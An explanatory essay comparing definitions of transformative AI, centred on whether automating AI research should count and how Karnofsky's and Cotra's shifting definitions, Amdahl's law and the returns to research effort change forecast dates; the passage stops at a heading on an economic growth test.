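# Whether automating AI research counts as transformative AI, and how the definition changes forecasts

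## What transformative AI means and where AI research comes in

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. It is defined by its effect on the world, unlike most related terms, which are defined by ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, regardless of how it is used.

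Since about 2022, several forecasters have tied their dates to an earlier event, when AI systems do most of the work of AI research and development. This work ("AI research" for short) includes the ideas, experiments, engineering and training that produce better AI systems. A forecaster who counts its automation as transformative AI will name an earlier year than one who waits for the economy to change, even if both expect the same future. Before comparing two forecasts, readers need to know what each forecaster counts as transformative AI and whether there is a good reason to count it.

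### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for a grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. His short definition covers AI that "precipitates" a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. He thought this left a great deal of room for judgment, so he added a longer one. Under the longer definition AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

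- AI systems could fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, with no human help, in developing another technology or set of technologies, and that technology ultimately gets wide credit as the most significant driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or for over 50% of total world wages, or for both.
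- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that is itself centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition.

Automated research was therefore part of the definition from the start, and was listed first. In 2021 Karnofsky built another definition around automated science alone. The scientist condition concerns what AI systems could do without people, though Karnofsky noted that human scientists might well keep working alongside them because they would be faster together. He set the bar at unaided research so that the AI of 2016 would fall well short of it.

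AI that does AI research fits this condition awkwardly. The condition requires "another technology", and Karnofsky contrasted it with the condition about AI-centred technology, where the transforming technology is AI itself. An AI system that only produces better AI could fall under either condition, depending on whether its successor counts as another technology. Under both, though, automating the research is not enough by itself, because the successor must then drive a transition.

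The scientist condition also has a timing problem, because it combines what AI can do at a given time with effects that people can judge only much later. Suppose AI systems could do all the work of scientists in 2030 and one of their inventions had remade the world by 2050. The 2030 systems would then meet the condition, but nobody could have known that in 2030. The jobs condition avoids this problem because it requires only that AI could do the work at the specified price. Karnofsky's view that a transformed economy would likely follow is a separate prediction. He acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, although he thought anything meeting the longer one would quite probably meet the shorter one.

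He also meant the term to be broad. AGI, superintelligence and high-level machine intelligence (then a name for AI that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person) would all likely satisfy the jobs condition, but AI could also be transformative without being any of these, by being highly capable in a few important domains. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years, partly because he saw many possible paths to it, some of which would not require AI to copy most of what a human brain does.

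### How large is "comparable to the industrial revolution"?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared Karnofsky's short definition with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition covers advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but doesn't specify what counts as radical. Michael Horowitz's, from the same year, covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a very wide range. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 definition covers systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Words like "could" and "may" affect forecast dates because AI meets such a definition once it has the potential for the change, even if the change never comes.

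Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative AI. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. The levels differ in how many parts of life the change touches and how extreme it is. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. The middle level, called simply "transformative AI", could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a general rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI could change the measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for this radical level, so a forecast that uses the middle definition is about a much smaller change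 than his.

In a later note, Open Philanthropy reported that most people who came across its definition of transformative AI misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar and usually means something far smaller. The note charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. On those measures, the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

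The chart shows the size of the change, but a comparison with the industrial revolution is still ambiguous. "The industrial revolution" can mean the century or so in which British manufacturing changed, or the whole shift to self-sustaining growth that began there and continues today. The comparison could concern the level that incomes finally reached, the rate at which they grew, or military power, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot next to world output. Attributing the change to one technology is even harder. They found no consensus that any single technology caused change on this scale; it seems to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other social factors. Historians still disagree about how much the steam engine contributed two centuries ago, so a test that depends on identifying the "most significant driver" of a transition could remain unresolved for a very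 long time. Some forecasters avoid these problems by replacing the comparison with a growth rate.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Definitions of transformative AI are vague about the size of the change, and people also differ over which moment they are dating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, separates three stages. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it, and outsiders may find this hard to verify. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable on a significant scale. Language models drafted most of the report's prose and the researchers checked it, but the scheme is simple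 enough to judge directly.

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, because a technology's economic effects can lag its arrival. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and they allow that very capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

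The main kinds of definition fall on these stages as follows.

| What the definition counts | Stage |
|---|---|
| AI that could match people at most or all work (AGI, high-level machine intelligence, Karnofsky's jobs condition) | Capability |
| AI that could do all of AI research | Capability |
| AI that could do all the work of scientists and whose inventions remake the world (Karnofsky's scientist condition) | Capability, with confirmation only after transformation |
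| An AI company that actually runs its research without people | Deployment, inside one company |
| World output growing several times faster than before | Transformation |
| AI that precipitates a transition like the industrial revolution | Capability if one dates the AI, transformation if one dates the transition |

The last row is surprising because it defines transformative AI by its effect, yet can date it before most of that effect arrives. Open Philanthropy forecast when transformative AI would be "developed", and specified in a footnote to its note that the impact need not have arrived by the forecast date, as long as developments in AI have more or less locked it in. It draws a comparison with 1810, when the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been all but guaranteed although most of it still lay ahead. Read this way, the effect determines which AI counts, and the forecast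 date is when that effect becomes locked in. One can argue that automating AI research is the development that locks it in.

The third stage starts well below Karnofsky's threshold. It would begin once AI had a measurable effect on labour markets, long before anyone would compare that effect to the Industrial Revolution.

### Assistance, acceleration and full automation

"AI doing AI research" can mean three things, which may arrive years apart. In AI-assisted research, people still do or direct essential parts of the work, and AI systems speed it up. Acceleration is a matter of degree, measured by the acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI progress goes with AI help than it would without. Full automation is the point at which AI research would continue at close to its usual pace with no human researchers.

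AI already assists AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a scale of six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, "AI collaborates", AI agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the results. At AL4, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts more than 90% of its AI research at AL3 or above. Claude "led" 26% of it in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, by November, AI agents put in 5.7 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. These are the companies' own counts, but even large errors in them would not change the conclusion that AI assists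 AI research today. Any definition of transformative AI that counts assistance has therefore already been met, which leaves nothing to forecast.

How much faster all this makes AI progress is a separate matter, and shares of work are a poor guide to it. Pistillo and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which some steps speed up and others do not. If AI systems take over a share *s* of the working time and do that part *k* times faster, while people do the rest at the old pace, the whole goes faster by a factor of

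1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*). This ceiling is 2 when half the working time is automated, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. Automating the last few human steps raises the ceiling more than automating all the earlier ones together, so a company in a race has a strong motive to do it.

The real speed-up factor can be far below the ceiling. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, making a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, standing up infrastructure, overseeing training) as well as research, so a figure like Claude's share of the company's merged code, above 90% by November 2026, mainly describes the engineering. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to claims about one of Anthropic's models, argues that any estimate also has to allow for people using AI on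 low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Its author would substantially shorten their own forecasts if they learned that the speed-up was much larger than they expect, so forecasts can depend heavily on a number that nobody outside the companies can check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader criticism that existing data come mostly from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect automation in real work. It proposes that companies track measures such as how researchers spend their time.

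Full automation also needs a threshold, and researchers set it in different places. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, ranks autonomy in AI research from L1 to L5. At L4, an AI system plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people set. At L5, the top level, it also identifies the research objectives and continues without routine human direction. The paper rates its own workflow between L2 and L4 depending on the task, and warns that the levels describe autonomy, not gains in productivity. Pistillo and colleagues set a stricter threshold, under which the process is complete only when no human directs, executes, reviews or authorizes anything, and AI agents have the capability and authority to do all of it. By their account, people today still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

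Requiring AI to have authority is odd if the aim is to measure what AI can do. A company might have systems capable of doing all its research but still have a human approve every release, either because the law requires it or because the company is cautious. Its research would be fully automated by the counterfactual standard given above, which is whether research *would* go on without people, but might never be by the Apollo standard. Forecasts that use the two standards could therefore differ by years, more because of regulation than technology.

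Large acceleration and full automation can also occur without each other. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an evaluation group's assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, objects that the company's argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Amdahl's formula supports this objection, since a tenfold speed-up is in principle compatible with people still doing a tenth of the original work. AI systems might also replace every researcher without speeding up research, if the experiments were limited by computing power all along.

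### Why count an event as transformative AI?

One reason to count an event as transformative AI is that the event is itself the transformation. A world economy that had changed as much as Britain's did after 1800 would qualify on this ground, but automated AI research hardly does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If machines replaced them all by doing the work better, and nothing else followed, the change would be irreversible but confined to one small sector. It would be narrowly transformative at most on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale.

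An event can also count because it *causes* the transformation, which is the natural sense of "precipitates". The case for AI research rests mainly on this sense. The argument is that automating AI research could start an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which yields better AI, fast enough to make years of progress in months. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems do, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is below 1, progress slows.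 Estimates from past data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

The causal reason depends heavily on those conditions. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data, and if experiments need ever more computing power as the largest models grow, the little evidence available suggests that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Superhuman AI would also still have to change the world outside the laboratory, where Chan and colleagues concede that experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Someone who gives the step from automated research to much better AI a 70% chance, and the step from there to a transformed world another 70%, should give the whole chain a 49% chance.

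Another reason, and the one that appeals most to planners, is that the automation of AI research may be the last useful moment to act. Chan and his co-authors warn that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins, and Open Philanthropy's remark about 1810 makes a similar point. A funder trying to improve the outcome gains little from a forecast of when the outcome will be obvious to everyone. But the last useful moment depends on what one wants to do. Safeguards on automated research have to be in place before the automation, so even the date of full automation is too late for them. Labour and education policy, as Sarma and colleagues point out, can follow the economic effects as they appear. This supports forecasting automated AI research, but it is a weaker reason to call it transformative AI, because a planner could just as easily ask for the date of automated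 AI research under its own name.

### What "either" and "both" do to a forecast

Forecasters usually report a median forecast, the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Public forecasting questions have resolution criteria, which are rules for what observation settles the question and who judges it. Karnofsky's definitions had none; he offered the longer one to help people imagine how they might decide for themselves. Criteria that anyone can check tend to be narrower than the idea behind them, and Sarma and colleagues suspect this makes the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those in surveys.

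When a definition has several conditions, the way it combines them also affects the date of transformative AI, purely as a matter of arithmetic. Transformative AI arrives with the earlier of two events if either is enough, and with the later one if both are required.

Suppose a forecaster gives automated AI research a 50% chance of happening by some year, and a transformed economy a 20% chance by the same year. The chance of at least one happening is the sum of the two chances minus the chance of both, so it depends on how the events are related. If a transformed economy only ever comes after automated AI research, the chance of both is the same as the chance of a transformed economy, 20%, and the chance of at least one is 50 + 20 − 20 = 50%. If the events are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and the chance of at least one is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60%.

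| What counts by the given year | Economy changes only after AI research is automated | Events independent |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 50% | 50% |
| Transformed economy | 20% | 20% |
| Either | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 20% | 10% |

The same person, with the same beliefs, can thus report anything from 10% to 60%. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion are close to the middle column, where "either" amounts to automated AI research and "both" amounts to a transformed economy. The choice of definition also shifts the median date. If the economy always changed exactly ten years after AI research was automated, the shift would be exactly ten years. In practice the lag is uncertain, and in some futures the economy never changes in this way, which pushes the median date for a transformed economy even later or leaves the forecaster without a median.

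Karnofsky's longer definition has three conditions, any one of which is enough. If three independent conditions each had a 4% chance of being met (illustrative figures, not his), the chance of meeting at least one would be about 11.5%, so a list of individually unlikely paths can support a forecast of 10%. For the same reason, one loose condition can badly distort the forecast. If AI-assisted AI research were one of the conditions, the probability would be 100% and the arrival date would be in the past, however demanding the other conditions were.

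## Karnofsky and Cotra lower the bar from all science to AI research

By 2021 Karnofsky had narrowed his target to something close to the first item on his 2016 list, AI that can do the work of scientists. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* still defines transformative AI by its effect, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". But he sets out to forecast a particular kind of AI that he thinks would have this effect, systems that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. He calls it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.

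PASTA is narrower than AGI, and Karnofsky chose it partly to avoid arguments about AGI. AI could do all of a laboratory's thinking without being able to teach children or run a restaurant. PASTA could also be a collection of systems. Karnofsky expected companies to train different systems for different jobs, such as writing papers, checking papers for errors, designing manufacturing processes and managing other AI systems. At some point these systems would together be able to do everything in science and technology that used to need a person, even if nobody had set out to build PASTA.

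### From more minds to faster growth

Karnofsky argues that new ideas come from minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. In 2021, computers could help with research but not do all of it, so the supply of people still limited how fast research could go. AI that could do all of it would remove that limit, because a company can copy a program, run the copies for as long as it needs them, and run them at different speeds. Some of these systems' ideas would be ways to make more of them, or to make them more cheaply. The additional systems would then have more ideas, and the cycle would repeat.

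He expected this to produce explosive scientific progress, and technologies as consequential as "digital people" (people who exist as computer simulations) or weapons that could wipe out humanity. He thought AI would only need to be as good as people at making more AI, not far cleverer than them.

If AI could do all of chemistry and biology but could not help make better or cheaper AI, the world would gain a large number of extra chemists and biologists once, but their work would not feed back into AI progress. AI research, together with the design and manufacture of chips, is the part of PASTA that makes the gains compound. In 2021, Karnofsky counted AI research as one scientific activity among many.

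His forecast was a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The year 2036 comes from his 2016 estimate of at least 10% within 20 years. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, sets these figures beside the forecasts he had drawn on:

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| A survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
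| Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| An estimate from the length and scale of past effort alone | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The rows don't all concern the same event. The surveyed researchers, for instance, gave dates for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which covers much more than science. Karnofsky says in a footnote that all the figures refer to AI at least as capable as PASTA, so they should, if anything, understate the probability of PASTA itself. He didn't think this made a major difference. That may be right for his purposes, because he wanted to know whether transformative AI was likely enough this century to deserve attention now, and a difference of a few years would not have changed his answer.

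### How much faster is faster?

A reader of Karnofsky's series objected in the comments that PASTA is defined as AI that automates the activities needed "to speed up" science, without specifying whether the speed-up is slight or a thousandfold. The commenter thought it quite likely that automation would be gradual and growth would stay near familiar rates. The commenter argued that if scientists of the past saw how much calculation, illustration and simulation machines now do, they might say we had already automated the vast majority of science, yet growth has not exploded. Going from 90% automated to 99% could likewise take years and feel like a continuation of past progress.

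Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make scientific progress dramatically faster than it has ever been. He agreed that this was not self-evident and that his series had not tightly proven it.

The objection is strong against "most of science" but weaker against "all of it". Amdahl's law helps explain why, since the work that isn't automated limits the speed-up. Steady automation can therefore produce very uneven acceleration. If the automated share of scientists' working time rose by one percentage point a year from 90% to 99%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10-fold to 100-fold, doubling from 50-fold to 100-fold in the last year alone.

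But the share has to be measured against the work that scientists do *now*. When computers took over calculation, scientists moved on to work that computers couldn't do. Science is therefore mostly automated relative to the tasks of 1900, but much less so relative to today's. This is how growth can look ordinary after a century of automation. People can keep moving to new tasks only as long as there are tasks that machines can't do, and PASTA by definition leaves none.

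Even then the definition doesn't guarantee much of a speed-up, because it sets no limit on price. If AI could do every scientific job but was so expensive that the world could afford only a tenth as many AI scientists as it has human ones, it would meet the definition but enlarge the research workforce by just 10%. The 2016 jobs condition required AI to cost roughly what people cost. PASTA drops this requirement and relies on the loop to make AI scientists cheaper and more numerous. Whether the loop does so is an empirical question that the definition can't settle.

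The same commenter also criticized the concept of transformative AI more generally. By the commenter's figures, the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. If the first period is the standard, software may already have met it. Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague and that he couldn't give it to superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions) as it stood, but he knew no better way to indicate what he meant. The commenter then asked why, in that case, anyone should try to forecast the year transformative AI arrives. The question is fair, since the 2021 definition had no more resolution criteria than the 2016 definitions.

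### Cotra's target in 2020

Karnofsky found Ajeya Cotra's forecast the most informative. Cotra was then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, and her report, known as "Bio Anchors", is still a draft and runs to more than 200 pages. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thought few people were likely to have read all of it, but that it had probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers. Karnofsky condensed Cotra's question in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. She wanted to know how much it would cost, based on the usual pattern of training costs, to train a brain-sized AI model to do the hardest things people do, and when someone could afford it.

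Cotra later explained that by "transformative" she meant a model that could do almost all the tasks of people who work remotely, especially the tasks involved in scientific research. This is close to PASTA, but it also includes a lot of office work.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considers six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train such a model. She put the most weight on hypotheses that start from today's neural networks, for which she used a formula:

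training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to do about what a person would do in a second. She centred this on 10^16 arithmetic operations, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. She centred it on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. A model with *P* parameters needs *K* × *P*^α training examples, where α is about 0.8.

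*H* is the **effective horizon length**, which is how long a model must work, in subjective seconds, to complete one training example and get feedback on it. A model learning to predict the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. A model learning to handle customer-service calls might need at most the few minutes a call lasts. A model learning to choose research projects might get no feedback until a project had succeeded or failed. Training with a one-hour horizon takes an hour's computation per example, 3,600 times as much as with a one-second horizon.

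Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. Depending on the horizon length she chose, her median for the training computation varied by a factor of ten million, from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

Cotra forecast three trends to turn the computation requirement into a date: how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how much money anyone would spend on a single training run. The model becomes affordable in the first year when that spending would buy the computation still needed. A simplified version shows how much the horizon matters. In 2020 Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^31 operations would have cost $100 trillion. Suppose somebody is willing to pay $100 billion, and hardware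 and algorithms each double in efficiency every two and a half years, roughly as she assumed, so that the cost halves every 15 months. The cost would fall the necessary thousandfold in ten halvings, or twelve and a half years, making the model affordable in the early 2030s. If the model needs 10^38 operations instead, it becomes affordable in the early 2060s.

Cotra's calculation was much more careful than this and used probability distributions instead of single numbers. Her overall median was 2050, which she thought roughly matched the model's results. The model estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, but someone would still have to train it.

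### AI research becomes enough

In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast, and the first change she listed was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had thought that the first transformative model would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can. She now thought it would be enough to automate "most of the tasks in ML [machine learning] research and engineering", provided that this sped up AI progress manyfold.

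Her reason was causal. Her earlier picture, which was also Karnofsky's, went like this:

1. AI automates science.
2. The world has far more scientists.
3. Technological progress feeds on itself and becomes explosive.

The new one put some steps in front:

1. AI automates AI research.
2. AI progress feeds on itself and becomes explosive.
3. The much better AI that results automates science, among other things.
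4. Technological progress feeds on itself and becomes explosive.

If the middle steps are quick, the world changes almost as soon after AI research is automated as it would have after science was automated. A commenter on Karnofsky's series had made this point more generally, saying that automating some tasks would be transformative directly, while automating others would be transformative indirectly, by rapidly leading to AI that could do the first kind. Karnofsky agreed with the direction of the argument.

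In Cotra's deliberately oversimplified example, human researchers at some date T need ten more years to work out how to train a scientist AI. If at T they magically receive AI developers that make the field go ten times faster, the work takes one year instead, and the scientist AI arrives at T + 1.

It helps to put dates on this. Let T be 2030.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research tenfold | 2030 |
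| Scientist AI, with the tenfold acceleration | 2031 |
| Scientist AI, at the human pace | 2040 |

In this example, someone who held the 2020 definition and ignored the acceleration would forecast 2040. Someone who accepted the acceleration but still waited for the scientist AI should forecast 2031, and someone with the 2022 definition would forecast 2030. Nine of the ten years between the first and last forecasts therefore come from what Cotra learned about the route to transformative AI, and one comes from the change in what she calls transformative AI.

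A threefold acceleration would shrink the ten years to three years and four months, and a twofold acceleration would shrink them to five years. The definition matters more when the acceleration is smaller, but the reason for adopting it is also weaker, because it assumed that the rest would follow quickly. Someone who expects a twofold acceleration shouldn't call automated AI research transformative on Cotra's grounds, because they would still expect to wait five years after it for a scientist AI.

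Cotra's definition is also somewhat loose. It sets two thresholds, "most of the tasks" and "manyfold", which can be far apart. By Amdahl's law, if AI did the tasks that fill 60% of researchers' working time, research could go at most two and a half times faster. Events since then suggest that the first threshold is easy to reach, or at least to claim. Anthropic's figures for its own research arguably meet it already, but nobody takes them to show that AI progress is going ten times faster. Whether AI meets the definition therefore depends mainly on "manyfold", which Cotra didn't quantify.

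Cotra also didn't expect the automation of AI research to happen all at once. One commenter suggested that the ability to automate AI development was a "deep core of intelligence", which would make many other abilities easy to acquire and might appear suddenly. Cotra answered that coding models could already automate a little of an AI researcher's work, and that later models would automate increasingly complex parts of it, perhaps rapidly. Her view is plausible, and it means that two people watching the same events could date her milestone a year or two apart.

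### A smaller model and a shorter horizon

The lower bar changed two of the inputs to her formula.

One was the size of the model. AI that can do one field's work should need fewer abilities than AI that can do every field's, so Cotra expected an appreciably smaller model to be enough. Size counts almost twice over in the formula, since a smaller model needs less computation per second and also fewer training examples. Cotra assumed that *P* rises in proportion to *F*, so the total goes up with *F* to the power of 1.8. A model a tenth of the size needs about 63 times less computation. (She gave no figure for how much smaller; the tenth is an example.)

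The other input was the horizon. In 2020 Cotra expected long horizons mainly because of one ability, learning new skills efficiently, as a person does when picking up a hard video game or an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. She thought that training a model to do this would require giving it many such skills to learn from scratch. Each skill would count as a single training example, so an example would last about as long as a person takes to acquire the skill. This had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours.

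In 2022 Cotra still thought so, having seen little evidence that anyone could train this ability with less compute than she had supposed, or that ordinary training could match human efficiency without it. But she had changed her mind about whether the first transformative model would need it. If the model's job is to speed up AI research, it can work on problems close to those it saw in training, and efficient learning can come later, perhaps as a result of the faster research.

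AI research also suits short-horizon training better than most sciences do. Models can learn from a huge amount of public and private code. Much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and hands-on work that went into the experiment. And a lot of AI research consists of trying small changes to a model's architecture or training procedure, which a machine can do by brute force, checking each result.

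Cotra now thought short horizons were more likely, so she looked at them more closely. Her shortest category in 2020 had covered horizons from one to about 1,000 subjective seconds, with an average (on a logarithmic scale) of about 32. She now put significant weight on a horizon of about one second, which amounts to scaling up the language models of the time to roughly the size of a brain. Going from 32 seconds to one cuts the computation by another factor of 32.

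The formula's values for *F*, *P* and *H* therefore reflect a judgment about what counts as transformative. Readers who see only the resulting dates can't tell that these values changed because the definition did.

### Her probabilities before and after

| Chance of transformative AI | Date given in 2020 | Date given in 2022 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 years |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 years |
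| 35% | between 2036 and 2050 | 2036 | up to 14 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 | 14 years |

Read by year, her probability for 2036 went from 15% to 35%, and for 2050 from 50% to 60%.

The figures are rough, and Cotra said she expected them to be volatile. Commenters noticed that they form an odd curve, which rises five percentage points from 2026 to 2030 and then twenty in the next six years. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, the chance that it arrives in the next four years is 15/65, or 23%. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is only 20%. Cotra defended a drop of this sort, arguing that spending on large training runs was growing fast from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades, so the years of rapid growth should carry more of the probability. She wasn't sure how the details worked out.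 She conceded that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028.

Cotra listed seven changes that made her dates earlier, "roughly in order of importance", and put the lower bar first, but she didn't estimate how many years each one accounted for. The next two were doubt about whether efficient learning was necessary and extra weight on one-second horizons. Much of the case for both depends on the lower bar, so one could attribute all three changes to it, or only the first.

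The other four are largely independent of it. Cotra now thought that money and AI assistance would speed up research before transformative AI arrived. AI techniques had kept improving with scale, though they might have stalled. Progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. And she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. On the simplified arithmetic above, with costs halving every 15 months, that correction moves the date four years earlier. A model a tenth of the size moves it seven and a half years earlier, and a horizon of one second instead of 32 moves it about six. These add up to far more than the ten years by which her median moved, partly because she had always given some weight to smaller models and short horizons, and partly because other considerations pushed the opposite way. For example, new research had suggested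 that large models need more training data than she had assumed.

Cotra's final numbers were personal judgments and didn't come from rerunning the model. She acknowledged two pressures on those judgments. Admitting a big change would make her earlier forecast look worse, while most of the people around her already believed in short timelines. We therefore can't calculate how much of the change in her forecast came from lowering the bar. That would have required her to forecast both targets separately on the same day.

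Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's 2020 forecast with foreseeing the effects of scale and the AI boom, but judges that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Other forecasters kept her method of estimating the computation but handled AI research differently. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE kept AGI as the target and treated the automation of AI research as an earlier step that shortens the wait. This has the advantage of keeping the nine years and the one year in the example above separate. Cotra later gave separate odds for several thresholds.

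### Does faster research need more researchers or more computers?

One commenter on the 2022 revision thought it assumed that human labour was by far the main constraint on AI research, and doubted this. The commenter argued that computing power limits even many small experiments and is a major constraint on work with the largest models, which produces most of the leading results. Automating the human labour would not remove that limit. Cotra had mentioned surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks, but the commenter pointed out that most of the surprise came from two of them, a set of mathematics problems and a broad test of knowledge, where the record-holders had combined fairly simple, mostly unoriginal techniques with an enormous amount of computation.

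This objection applies to the ten-years-to-one illustration. Suppose five of the ten years are spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI developers can't shorten that wait. If they do the remaining work ten times faster than people, the other five years shrink to six months. The scientist AI then arrives after five and a half years, which means the field has moved less than twice as fast.

The commenter conceded that a shortage of labour holds back one kind of work, speeding up computers through better chips and specialised training algorithms. But this field is narrower and much of the knowledge in it is private, so AI would have less to learn from. This weakens one of Cotra's reasons for thinking AI research would be easy to automate.

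Cotra's definition can formally survive the objection, because she required AI progress to speed up manyfold. If limited computing power prevents that, automating the tasks doesn't meet her bar. But the bar is then no longer low. Much of the reason for bringing the date forward was that a modest coding model would be enough, and if the field also needs far more computing power to go manyfold faster, the date moves back again. The main question is how much faster AI progress would go with unlimited researchers and the same computers. Ample labour can reduce the computing power needed by designing better experiments, catching errors before an expensive run and learning more from small models. Economists have since tried to estimate how far labour can substitute for computing power. Chan and colleagues, as noted earlier, found the little evidence there is discouraging if experiments must keep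 growing with the largest models.

### Would automated search find anything big?

Another commenter accepted Cotra's timeline for AI capabilities but questioned whether they would lead to an explosion in AI progress. The commenter expected expert-level programming and brute-force search to yield some progress, likely substantial, because so much of AI research consists of trying small changes. But such a search may find only small changes, and AI that can automate science might require something much bigger, such as a training method that needs far fewer examples. Nobody has a ready list of candidates for that, and looking for them is much more like research in other sciences. The commenter thought an explosion was possible but asked for evidence that it was likely, particularly that small changes could add up to at least a tenfold gain in efficiency.

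Another participant in the discussion cited a 2020 estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a celebrated 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years. At ten times that pace, the same gain would take eight or nine months. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the gain came from tinkering and how much from genuinely new ideas, which is what the commenter wanted to know. Cotra also had reservations about such figures, because many researchers had worked directly on a narrow, well-defined test. She expected slower progress towards a transformative model, which nobody can yet measure their work against. She had therefore assumed that efficiency would double about every two and a half years, rather than every 16 months as Hernandez and Brown had found.

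The objection is strongest against the third step of Cotra's new chain, where better AI leads to AI that can automate science. She had assumed that the *first* transformative models wouldn't need to learn efficiently, because they would help invent efficient learning or something as good. If they can't, because inventing it requires the abilities they lack, AI research could be largely automated and go much faster for a while, then run out of easy improvements while science still depends on humans. That would meet her 2022 bar but not her 2020 bar.

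## The economic growth test

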